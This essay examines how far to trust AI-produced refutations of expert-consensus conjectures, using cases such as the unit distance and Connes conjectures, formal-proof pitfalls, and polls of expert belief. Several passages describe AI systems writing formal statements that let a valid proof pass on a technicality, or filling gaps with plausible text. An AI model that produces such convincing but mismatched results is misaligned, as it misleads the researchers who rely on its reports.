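# Calibrating trust when an AI system contradicts established expert consensus

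## What it means for a machine to contradict the experts

Expert consensus on a question is the answer most specialists expect to be right, whether or not anyone has proved it. AI systems now sometimes report that such an answer is wrong. A researcher who receives such a report has to decide how much to believe it, often before anyone has examined it properly. Most of the cases that have since been settled come from mathematics.

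In May 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. One was the unit distance conjecture, a limit Erdős proposed on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Specialists had tried for decades to prove it, but the model produced an argument that it is false (OpenAI, 2026). Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that "perhaps most experts" had believed the conjecture.

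A researcher who is handed such an argument can dismiss it, check it, or rely on it unchecked. Experts usually dismiss claims to have settled a famous problem. When another claimed proof appeared on P versus NP, the question of whether there is always a fast way to find an answer when there is a fast way to check one, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* that experts think "oh boy, not another one". They can react this way without knowing where the error is, or even that there is one. This habit saves a great deal of time, but it would have led researchers to reject the unit distance argument, whose result was correct.

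Checking takes time and the right training. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, knew the relevant number theory and soon convinced himself that the argument was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. He could either rely on colleagues or suspend judgement.

### The basic terms

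A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or disproved. The word is a poor guide to how many people believe the statement. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a conjecture as an idea that mathematicians believe to be true. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes it as one that some mathematicians believe, which is closer to how the profession uses the term.

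A simple example is the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is a prime number (one with no divisors except 1 and itself) for every whole number n from 0 upward. It holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is a counterexample, a case that breaks the general claim. The multiplication 41 × 41 = 1,681 is a certificate, meaning data published with a result that let others confirm it by a routine calculation. Together they make a refutation, which is any argument, object or computation that shows a claim to be false.

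A proof is a chain of logical steps, each following from earlier ones, that ends at the claim. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London points out that we can tell without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. The proof is that any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for whole numbers a and b, and their product is 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is odd.

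Most proofs in journals mix ordinary language with symbols and leave steps to the reader, as the philosopher Alan Baker explains in an encyclopedia article, *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* (2009, revised 2025). Baker's extreme example is "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes". Both statements are true, but the steps from the first to the second are missing. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It would reject Baker's example until someone wrote out the missing steps.

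The other terms describe degrees of belief. Suppose a journal has received 200 claimed solutions to a famous problem, and only one was correct. The base rate, or how often something happens in a comparable group of cases, is 1 in 200. An editor who knows nothing else about the next submission should give it the same 0.5% chance of being correct, which is its prior probability. Then a referee skims the paper and finds no error. If referees who skim pass every correct paper and one in twenty wrong ones, about eleven of 200 such submissions would pass, and only one of those would be correct. The posterior probability, the editor's estimate after the new evidence, is therefore about 9%, up from 0.5%, so the paper is still probably wrong.

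Mathematicians have beliefs about how likely a conjecture is to be true, but they rarely put numbers on them. Gowers wrote that his probability that the unit distance conjecture was false had been "quite low", and that he believed this was the common view.

### One case against every case

One failure refuted the toy conjecture despite forty successes. A general claim covers every case, usually infinitely many, so a proof has to deal with all of them, while a refutation needs only one that fails. A single example is enough to prove that something exists, but proving that it doesn't exist requires ruling out every candidate.

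Some general claims cannot be refuted by a single example. The unit distance conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. The refutation had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove something about all of them, so it was as much a proof as a counterexample.

Finding a counterexample can be far harder than checking it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. The P versus NP problem is whether such a gap is ever unavoidable. Most specialists expect it is, though the question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

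Mathematicians disagree about how AI systems find results that experts missed. In the best-known case, a formula found by AI and short enough for a social media post refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed, in July 2026. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are too many polynomials for people to check but not too many for machines. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counted 1,299 equations that a formula of that size would have to satisfy at once, far more than it has coefficients to adjust, and concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find one. Tao's count seems the better guide to how hard the search was. But the dispute hardly matters when deciding whether to believe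 the formula, since the same calculation confirms it however the machine found it.

Whether a machine claims a proof or a counterexample matters more before anyone has checked the claim. Gowers at first misheard the news about the unit distance conjecture and spent an evening believing that the model had proved it. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because a program might find one by trying many things and getting lucky, without deep insight. By that reasoning, a machine's claim to have refuted a conjecture deserves a somewhat higher prior than a claim to have proved an equally famous one.

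A short counterexample can also take a long time to check. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample would be a single even number, which a machine could print on one line. Computers have already confirmed every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the number would have to be larger than that, and confirming it directly would mean ruling out tens of quadrillions of possible pairs. The machine would have supplied a specific number without a practical way to verify it.

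### Three kinds of consensus

"The experts believe it" can describe three quite different situations.

An AI system may contradict a result that experts have proved. For example, every map on a flat sheet can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a computer's help in 1976, and Georges Gonthier later checked a proof of it with a proof assistant. If an AI system reported a map that needs five colours, either the report or the proof would be wrong, or the two would concern different statements. An error in the report is by far the most likely explanation, and a four-colouring of the map would confirm it.

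The balance between machine and experts is more even when a theorem rests only on a published argument. Two prominent twentieth-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each claimed a proof of the Jacobian conjecture, but others found subtle errors in both, according to Monash Lens. Baker notes that people formally checking proofs have found gaps they had to fill, even when the proofs were sound.

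More often, the experts hold a belief that has evidence behind it but no proof. Goldbach's conjecture is the standard example. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" of its truth, and testing since then has added to the case. Long runs of successes can mislead, as the toy conjecture shows on a small scale. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has computed, yet mathematicians know that it eventually becomes too low. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, the bound Baker gives puts the first failure before about 8 × 10³⁷⁰, which is still far beyond any direct search.

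Computer tests of small cases are better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than for most conjectures. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow with the number, and every even number around 100,000 has at least 500. A counterexample is therefore most likely to be among the small cases that computers have already tested.

A machine can contradict a belief of this kind without violating logic, but the new evidence has to outweigh the old. Such beliefs often hold up. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) opens with a passage from 1859 in which Bernhard Riemann called his hypothesis "very probable", and the AI proof of November 2026 showed that he was right. Days later, two AI companies each proved that VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP, also as conjectured (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in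 my kitchen*). For P≠NP itself, *Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) reports a 2019 poll by William Gasarch in which 88% of all respondents and 99% of the experts expected the two to differ.

The third kind is a working assumption or a hope. People adopt the statement because it is natural, or because much would follow from it, and then build on it. The Jacobian conjecture seems to belong here. Mathematicians had proved it in special cases and wanted it to be true, but opinion was apparently divided on whether it was. The evidence for that division is thin. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, got it by asking the chatbot Claude, and the same answer included the false claim that no counterexample existed, two days after Claude had helped to find one. If opinion was divided, the refutation went against what some specialists hoped and confirmed what others suspected,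 so it would be an overstatement to say that a machine overturned expert consensus.

Outsiders can mistake experts' hope that a conjecture is true for a well-supported belief. It helps to ask whether anyone seriously tried to disprove it. Computers have tested Goldbach's conjecture on many even numbers, any of which could have disproved it. For the unit distance conjecture, Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort probably went into proving it, and Gowers, who had given the problem a little thought, never considered trying to disprove it, so eighty years without a counterexample were weaker evidence than they seemed.

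### The four forms of a machine refutation

What the machine hands over decides who can check it and what they must take on trust.

| Form | What arrives | How an outsider confirms it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit object | A number, formula or diagram, written out in full | Repeats a calculation | Very little, if the calculation is short |
| Large computation | A program and its output | Reruns it, or writes a separate program | The code and the hardware |
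| Long written argument | Pages of prose and formulas | Reads every step, with specialist training | That the readers missed no gap |
| Computer-checked proof | A proof in a formal language | Runs the proof assistant and reads the statement | The proof assistant, and the translation of the claim into its language |

The Jacobian counterexample is explicit, and the web page *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies it with a short piece of code. Large computations have troubled philosophers since the four-colour proof of 1976, which contained more cases than a person could check. Baker compares accepting the output of such computations to taking the word of an expert with a good track record.

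Written arguments require the most work from human readers. A great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust it. Buzzard told Roytburg in July 2026 that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text, since they have no reputation to lose. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing with Alon and colleagues, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The unit distance argument was a mild test for readers. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that it fits into a few pages and suspected that people would have been less willing to check a somewhat longer version.

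Computer-checked proofs make most of that reading unnecessary. The Riemann proof arrived as 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person will ever read through, and no one had to read them for the proof to be checked. A single result can also be checked in more than one proof assistant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the Jacobian formula in Isabelle within about a day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others checked it in Lean.

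Few fields other than mathematics could supply cases like these. OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise, people can check the proofs, and a long argument works only if it holds together from beginning to end. A correct refutation also stays correct, so anyone studying trust can go back and ask who was right to doubt it. In medicine or economics, a machine and the specialists may disagree for years with nothing to settle the matter. The mathematical record is incomplete, however. As Wood points out, a celebrated success does not show all the times that an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong, and hardly anyone writes up those failures.

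## Checking that the machine refuted the claim experts hold

A correct refutation can fail to disprove the experts' claim if it refutes a slightly different statement. Checking statement fidelity means checking whether the machine refuted the statement the experts meant. It makes sense to do this first, because comparing two statements usually takes less time than checking an argument, and if the statements don't match, there may be no need to check the argument.

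### Writing out the claim

Goldbach's conjecture shows how easily a refuted claim can differ from the one experts hold. In conversation, people often state it as "every even number is the sum of two primes", which is false for 2 because the smallest sum of two primes is 2 + 2 = 4. This counterexample isn't a discovery, because the conjecture covers only even numbers greater than 2, and people who leave out that condition expect the listener to supply it.

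A researcher checking a machine's refutation can begin by writing out the experts' claim in full, including the assumptions that specialists leave unsaid. Some of these will be in the introduction of the paper that posed the conjecture, or in a sentence that sets conventions for a whole chapter. Others may not be written down anywhere. The researcher then writes out the statement that the machine refuted and checks whether the two statements cover the same objects, whether each concerns all of those objects or only sufficiently large ones, and whether both claim the same property for them.

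Finally, the researcher looks for the smallest change of wording that would exclude the counterexample. If adding "greater than 2" rescues the conjecture, and specialists agree that they meant this all along, the machine has found an error in the wording and the experts' belief is as well supported as before. If the conjecture can only be rescued by adding a condition nobody had thought of, the experts were wrong. In less clear cases, where a repair looks natural but nobody wrote it down beforehand, the best person to ask is the one who posed the conjecture.

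### How often the wording is at fault

Most conjectures, unlike famous ones, have not had decades of readers to refine their wording. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied how language models handle these ordinary conjectures. They built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. After filtering, it held 1,924 conjectures that a language model had labelled as open. The team drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

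Three OpenAI models worked on the sample in turn. The first received the full paper and could search the web. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts, and could not search the web.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
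| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| All | | 200 | 70 | 55 |

A new instance of the same model then reviewed each of the 125 answers, and 84% passed, including all 17 from the third pass.

Most of the counterexamples were unremarkable. Another model review classed about 60% of those from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. It classed the rest as standard constructions, which a specialist could build from familiar examples by routine methods. But in the third pass, five of the six counterexamples required a choice that was not obvious.

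The reviewing model also assessed whether whoever posed each conjecture might have implicitly excluded the case that broke it. It attributed "a significant portion" of the first- and second-pass counterexamples to imprecise wording. Some were extreme cases, such as when one model answered a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another conjecture concerned graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them, and the model offered a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample".

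Some of the model's answers included a paragraph headed "Scope", stating that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as written. These answers often went on to list amendments that would block the counterexample. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the authors had meant the amended version in at least some cases. A researcher who receives such an answer should read the "Scope" paragraph first, since it may already contain the needed amendment.

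The prompts had asked the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, so such an instruction does not solve the problem. The correctness review does not solve it either, because the reviewer had to confirm that the object met the stated conditions and violated the stated conclusion, and a graph with one vertex can pass that test. The 84% therefore measures how often one copy of a model agreed with another about the text as written, and the two copies may share mathematical errors. Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures "should not be interpreted as rates of newly solved open problems".

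They also found that it is hard to write out a claim with its assumptions. For the second and third passes, they used a model to extract from each paper whatever a reader would need to understand the conjecture. Even after they refined the instructions and tried stronger models, a reviewing model often flagged missing context that was necessary. Authors state many assumptions only in the introduction, and sometimes omit those that are clear to people in the same subfield.

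These conjectures mostly had no expert consensus behind them. The team points out that the open conjectures in papers include some that nobody has yet attempted, and refuting one of those may contradict only the people who wrote the paper. Loose wording is therefore a likely explanation when a machine quickly refutes a minor recent conjecture. The published statement of a famous conjecture is less likely to be careless, so the greater danger is that the machine or its user restated it wrongly.

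### Rules for admitting a counterexample

Suvrit Sra, a mathematician at the Technical University of Munich, had to decide which machine refutations to count. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, collected more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over twelve months and proposed three criteria for admitting new ones:

1. The refuted statement appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample.
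2. The original conditions and quantifiers (phrases such as "for every" and "there exists") are fully preserved.
3. Others can verify the refutation independently, for example by exact arithmetic or with a proof assistant.

The first criterion excludes statements that someone invented in order to refute them. The second excludes refutations of a strengthened or otherwise modified claim. Sra accepts that the modified claim may sometimes be more natural, but still excludes it unless it too had already appeared in public.

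One of Sra's own entries shows why the second criterion matters. In 2009 Borcea and Brändén asked whether a certain inequality holds for a broad class of polynomials. A positive answer would have implied an older conjecture by Lieb about matrices. GPT-5 Pro found a polynomial in five variables for which the inequality fails. This does not refute Lieb's conjecture, because a weaker claim can be true even when a stronger claim that implies it is false. Mathematicians have proved Lieb's conjecture for matrices up to size 13, and Sra used the size-five case to show that no single matrix of the kind Lieb considered could produce the new polynomial. A headline announcing that AI had refuted Lieb's conjecture would therefore have been wrong, even though every calculation behind it was right.

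The three criteria guard against a machine changing the claim, but not against authors stating it carelessly. The one-vertex graph could satisfy all three, so reviewers still need to look for a small repair to the claim.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant checks the steps of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the experts meant. Someone has to translate their claim into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In February 2026 Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote it without supervision from an expert in Lean. One danger Tao listed was a subtle error in the formal statement that allows a proof on a technicality, especially when an AI system also wrote the statement.

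Tao had seen this happen twice the month before, in a project to translate results about prime numbers into Lean. One case concerned Erdős problem 392, which is about writing n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) as a product of as few factors as possible, none larger than n. For n = 6, the obvious product, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6, has six factors, but 6 × 6 × 5 × 4 gives the same result with four. The goal was to prove that "at most" a certain number of factors is enough, but Tao (2026) explained in *Fixing a sign error in Erdos 392* that the request to the AI system said "at least" instead. The system produced a valid proof of this mistaken version by using the obvious product, which has plenty of factors.

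Lean did not flag the error. Tao noticed it from a diagram of how the project's results depended on one another, which showed no connection between the final theorems and the lemmas (intermediate results) that were supposed to lead to them. The proofs were also suspiciously short. Contributors finished the proof of the intended statement about five weeks later.

The other error was harder to spot. When Lean divides one whole number by another, it rounds the result down, so 3/2 becomes 1 and n^(3/2) in one of the project's inequalities became n^1. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding formal proofs, quickly proved this unintended inequality. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) took the blame for not reviewing the translation, which had come from an AI coding assistant and "looked" right. Tao added that a person might have noticed that the lemma was strangely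 easy to prove, whereas an automated tool may not.

Tao expected the division error to come to light eventually even without a careful reader, because a wrong lemma causes trouble when someone tries to use it later in the project. A refutation is normally the last result, so no later step would expose an error in it, and a person has to read its statement and every definition the statement uses.

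Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's discussion forum, described another way for a formal proof to look more convincing than it is. If the declarations before a theorem contradict one another, anything can be proved from them. Rute thought such tricks had been rare up to then. Errors in translating problems into formal statements seem to be more common. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, used software to compare formal statements with the ordinary-language problems behind them. On one standard set of test problems, it put the share of mismatches at 15.2%, even though Lean's core checker had accepted all the proofs. The figure is rough because the software measures similarity between texts, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate human experts had found.

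Someone reading a formal refutation should look for conditions that the experts stated but the formal version omits. Dropping a condition makes a general claim easier to refute, because more objects can serve as counterexamples. With a formal proof, the reader should look for conditions the experts never stated, since these make the claim easier to prove by reducing the cases it covers.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

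The best-known dispute of this kind centred on a missing condition. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that its Astra model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Astra had also translated the argument into Lean, which accepted the proof with no step left open. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

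The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of reversible moves that can follow one another, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Mathematicians can construct from any group its group von Neumann algebra, which keeps some information about the group and loses the rest. Connes conjectured that, for certain groups, the algebra keeps enough information to identify the group.

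The groups must have Kazhdan's property (T) and be ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". Property (T) is a form of rigidity. Roughly, if a group with this property acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some vector, it leaves some other vector fixed. The conjugates of a move g are the moves of the form "undo h, do g, do h", where h is any move in the group. In an ICC group, every move except the one that does nothing has infinitely many different conjugates.

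Without the ICC condition, the conjecture has a simple counterexample. One group consists of turning the hand of a four-hour clock by zero, one, two or three hours. The other consists of flipping neither, either or both of two light switches. Each group has four moves, but the groups are different because doing any flip twice restores the switches, while a one-hour turn must be done four times to bring the hand back. Their von Neumann algebras are nevertheless the same. Both groups have property (T), as every finite group does, but neither is ICC. They therefore don't refute the conjecture as stated, just as the number 2 doesn't refute Goldbach's conjecture, which covers only even numbers greater than 2.

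An objection to OpenAI's disproof was circulating within weeks. In a footnote, Sra noted an allegation that the AI system had "silently used a group with an infinite center". The centre of a group consists of the moves that give the same result whether they come before or after any other move. Such a move has only one conjugate, itself, so a group with an infinite centre cannot be ICC. If the allegation were true, Astra would have refuted a version of the conjecture with one condition missing.

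In September the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon drew attention to a paper in which J. L. Nielsen called the disproof invalid. Nielsen had followed the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and reported "two independent paths to failure". According to the abstract, Lean had accepted formal versions of both objections, and the conjecture remained open.

Lean had accepted both the disproof and the objections to it. Unless Lean itself is faulty, two results that it accepts under the same standard axioms cannot contradict each other, so at least one of them must mean something different from what its author said it meant. Running Lean again would not show which one. Someone had to compare the definitions in the code with the ones specialists use, or examine the groups directly.

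An operator algebraist (a specialist in algebras of this type) had reached the same conclusion as OpenAI by a different method. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed two different groups with the same von Neumann algebra and proved that both are ICC and have property (T). Zhou worked with GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement.

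Both constructions build each group from a commutative part, D, and a second group, H, that moves the elements of D around. The algebra depends only on how H acts on a probability space derived from D, so two different groups can have the same algebra if those actions match. In OpenAI's basic pair, H stays the same and D changes. Every element of one version of D returns to its start after two repetitions, while the other version has elements that need four. This is the same difference as between the light switches and the clock, but inside an infinite group. Zhou kept D and H the same and changed only how H acts on D.

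OpenAI's and Zhou's proofs use different groups, so a defect in OpenAI's group would not affect Zhou's. A flaw in the shared plan would invalidate both proofs, but the plan uses a standard fact about such algebras, and the allegation that Sra noted concerned one particular group. For the conjecture to remain open, as Nielsen concluded, Zhou's proof would also have to fail.

So the conjecture is false in the form Connes stated. Weisstein's entry in the online reference work MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists it as disproved, credits OpenAI and describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). Zhou describes them the same way. Neither answers Nielsen point by point, and nobody else seems to have published such an answer, so the case for OpenAI's own groups is a little weaker than the case against the conjecture. The alleged defect is at least specific. For an element of D, the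 ICC condition depends on whether H moves it to infinitely many different places, which a specialist can work out without reading any Lean.

It is less clear that the machine contradicted the experts. According to Zhou, specialists had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad, because mathematicians had since found many more groups with property (T) than Connes had in mind. Connes's main examples were higher rank lattices, a family of groups with a strong geometric structure. In 2023 Cyril Houdayer formulated a narrower conjecture for these lattices alone, and the new counterexamples don't refute it. This restriction is a much larger change than adding "greater than 2" to Goldbach's conjecture, so the refutation of the original is more than a quibble about wording. But Houdayer published the narrower version three years before the machine's result, which suggests that specialists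 already doubted the broad one.

Timothy Gowers raised a similar doubt about another result from the same OpenAI release, a group that is not sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of finitely many cards can imitate it closely, as SiliconANGLE explains. Before August 2026, nobody had found a non-sofic group. OpenAI called its result a counterexample to the "soficity conjecture". According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed that all groups are sofic, and would instead call the result the first example of a non-sofic group.

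## Estimating how often experts are wrong

After confirming that the AI system addressed the right claim, the researcher needs a prior probability that experts are wrong about it. The researcher can estimate this by taking a group of comparable expert beliefs whose truth is now known and calculating the fraction that were false. The estimate depends heavily on which beliefs are included.

### Why resolved problems give a poor error rate

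djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade.

Those shares are not an error rate for experts, because a counterexample contradicts experts only if they expected the opposite. On some problems, they did not clearly favour either answer. The first non-sofic group, for instance, may have contradicted very little expert opinion.

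It is also unclear what counts as a counterexample. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that, for every number N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Vinogradov showed that this fails for some N, so on a literal reading he found a counterexample to that claim, even though everyone calls the result a theorem.

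Counting only counterexamples also misses some refutations. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 78 of the results (21%) as counterexamples and most of the others as general proofs, a category that includes general arguments showing that a claim is false.

The bigger difficulty is that many of the problems remain unsolved. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Suppose each was a conjecture that experts believed, and that the 78 counterexamples were the only refutations. Then at least 2% of the experts' beliefs were false. If every unsolved conjecture were also false, the figure would be 93%. We can't use the release to narrow that range, because the solved problems are not a random sample.

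Whether a problem gets solved can depend on which answer is right. The computer scientist William Gasarch gave an example in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (2011), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. Gasarch believed that P and NP were different, but if told only that someone had solved the problem, he would have guessed that they were equal. Proving them equal takes one fast algorithm, while proving them different means ruling out every possible algorithm, and he was more confident that this second task was hard than that P and NP were different.

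A person can therefore hold both views without contradiction. The first is about all the ways the world might be, and the second is about the cases in which somebody finds out. Base rates from resolved problems describe only those cases, whereas a prior has to cover all the possibilities.

### What the Erdős problems can add

A list compiled before the answers were known avoids part of this problem, since nobody could choose the entries for their outcomes. Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems is close to such a list. In August 2026 it held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The solved problems include conjectures that turned out true, others that turned out false, and questions without a yes-or-no answer.

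Dividing the number of disproved entries by the number either proved or disproved would give the share of settled claims that were false, but not the share of expert beliefs that were false. Erdős posed thousands of questions, some ambiguous, and Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each. For many obscure questions, there was probably no community of specialists with an opinion. The calculation would give the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians generally believed, the same weight as a question that nobody had looked at in forty years.

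The labels can also be out of date. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted what seemed to be the first solution of an Erdős problem by a language model working alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Yearly counts from such a database would partly measure when people searched the literature.

A better comparison group would include only entries where someone recorded an expectation before the answer was known. Building it would require reading the original papers one by one, and the group would be much smaller.

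### Measuring how strongly experts believe something

Polls are the most direct measure of belief, but mathematicians rarely hold them. Gasarch's three polls on P versus NP are an exception, with 100 respondents in 2002, 152 in 2012 and 124 in 2019, according to Computational Complexity (2019). Lipton gives the share who expected P and NP to differ as 61%, 83% and 88%, respectively. Gasarch's own summary puts the 2019 figure at "about 80%", so even a simple percentage from a small poll is somewhat uncertain.

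The respondents were not a random sample of specialists. For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had at hand. The 99% figure for experts in 2019 covers people who, in Gasarch's judgement, had thought about the problem a lot. These people know the evidence best, but they have also spent years in a field that takes P≠NP for granted, so their opinions aren't independent.

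The rise from 61% to 88% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody came close to a proof in those years. More failed attempts at a fast algorithm may have persuaded some doubters, or the later polls may have reached different people.

Prizes are a weaker signal. Erdős offered anything from $10 to thousands of dollars for a solution, with larger sums for problems that seemed important or difficult, so the size of a prize is little evidence of which answer he expected. Even different prizes for a proof and a counterexample are ambiguous. For a conjecture about cycles in graphs, posed with András Gyárfás, Erdős offered $100 for a proof and $50 for a counterexample. He may have thought a proof would be harder to find, or he may just have wanted one more.

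Researchers also reveal which conjectures they believe by assuming them in their own theorems. A conditional theorem has the form "if this conjecture is true, then so is this other statement". Computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a great many conditional theorems. A large number of them assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so each extra variable multiplies this minimum by a constant factor.

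Having many conditional theorems shows that an assumption is useful, but not that people are sure of it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that "we can't be completely confident" in the strong assumptions computer scientists relied on because they lacked the tools to prove that problems are hard. Still, Fortnow thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. The examples included the unique games conjecture, which says that even rough solutions to a certain kind of puzzle are hard to find, and a stronger form of ETH. Ten years later, an AI system had proved the first and refuted the second.

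Conditional theorems do provide some evidence, because each one is a chance to disprove the assumption. If the conclusion turns out false, the assumption must be false too. But a false assumption doesn't make the conclusion false, as with Lieb's conjecture. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true. They have lost an argument in their favour, though, so a researcher who had counted them as established has to re-examine each one.

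### Whether confidence has tracked the truth

Gasarch wrote down reasons for believing several of these assumptions roughly two years before AI systems settled them, and published the notes unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Besides ETH, the notes covered two assumptions about everyday tasks. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and in APSP, it is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network. The best known methods took about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and specialists widely believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

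In October 2026 Anthropic found an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps and one for all-pairs shortest paths, with whole-number distances, that takes about n^2.9995. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis and had also proved the unique games conjecture, so Gasarch's score was "1-for-4".

The reasons in the notes are more informative than the score. For P≠NP, Gasarch listed the many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, then gave a structural reason that seemed more compelling. A fast algorithm for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which includes a huge range of apparently hard tasks. For the other three assumptions, Gasarch had failed attempts but no comparable theorem, and said so with regret. A better algorithm for any of the 15 to 20 problems then known to be equivalent to 3SUM would improve them all, but that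 group is much smaller than NP.

All three assumptions that lacked the structural reason turned out to be false. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking experts what their confidence is based on. Failed attempts show that a thing is hard for the people who tried. Numerical evidence can mislead in a similar way, as it did for the Pólya and Mertens conjectures.

The 3SUM case also shows that experts can be wrong by very little. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the work by about 1%, ignoring constant factors, which may well be large enough to cancel the gain. This refutes the belief that nobody could reduce the exponent at all, but so far nobody has refuted the belief that 3SUM takes roughly quadratic time. A conjecture that specifies an exact threshold is easier to refute than a vague one, so we should give it a lower prior probability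 of being true.

Experts made a larger error about matrix multiplication. The fewest steps needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. Aaronson was sceptical but had no strong argument that it was larger. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

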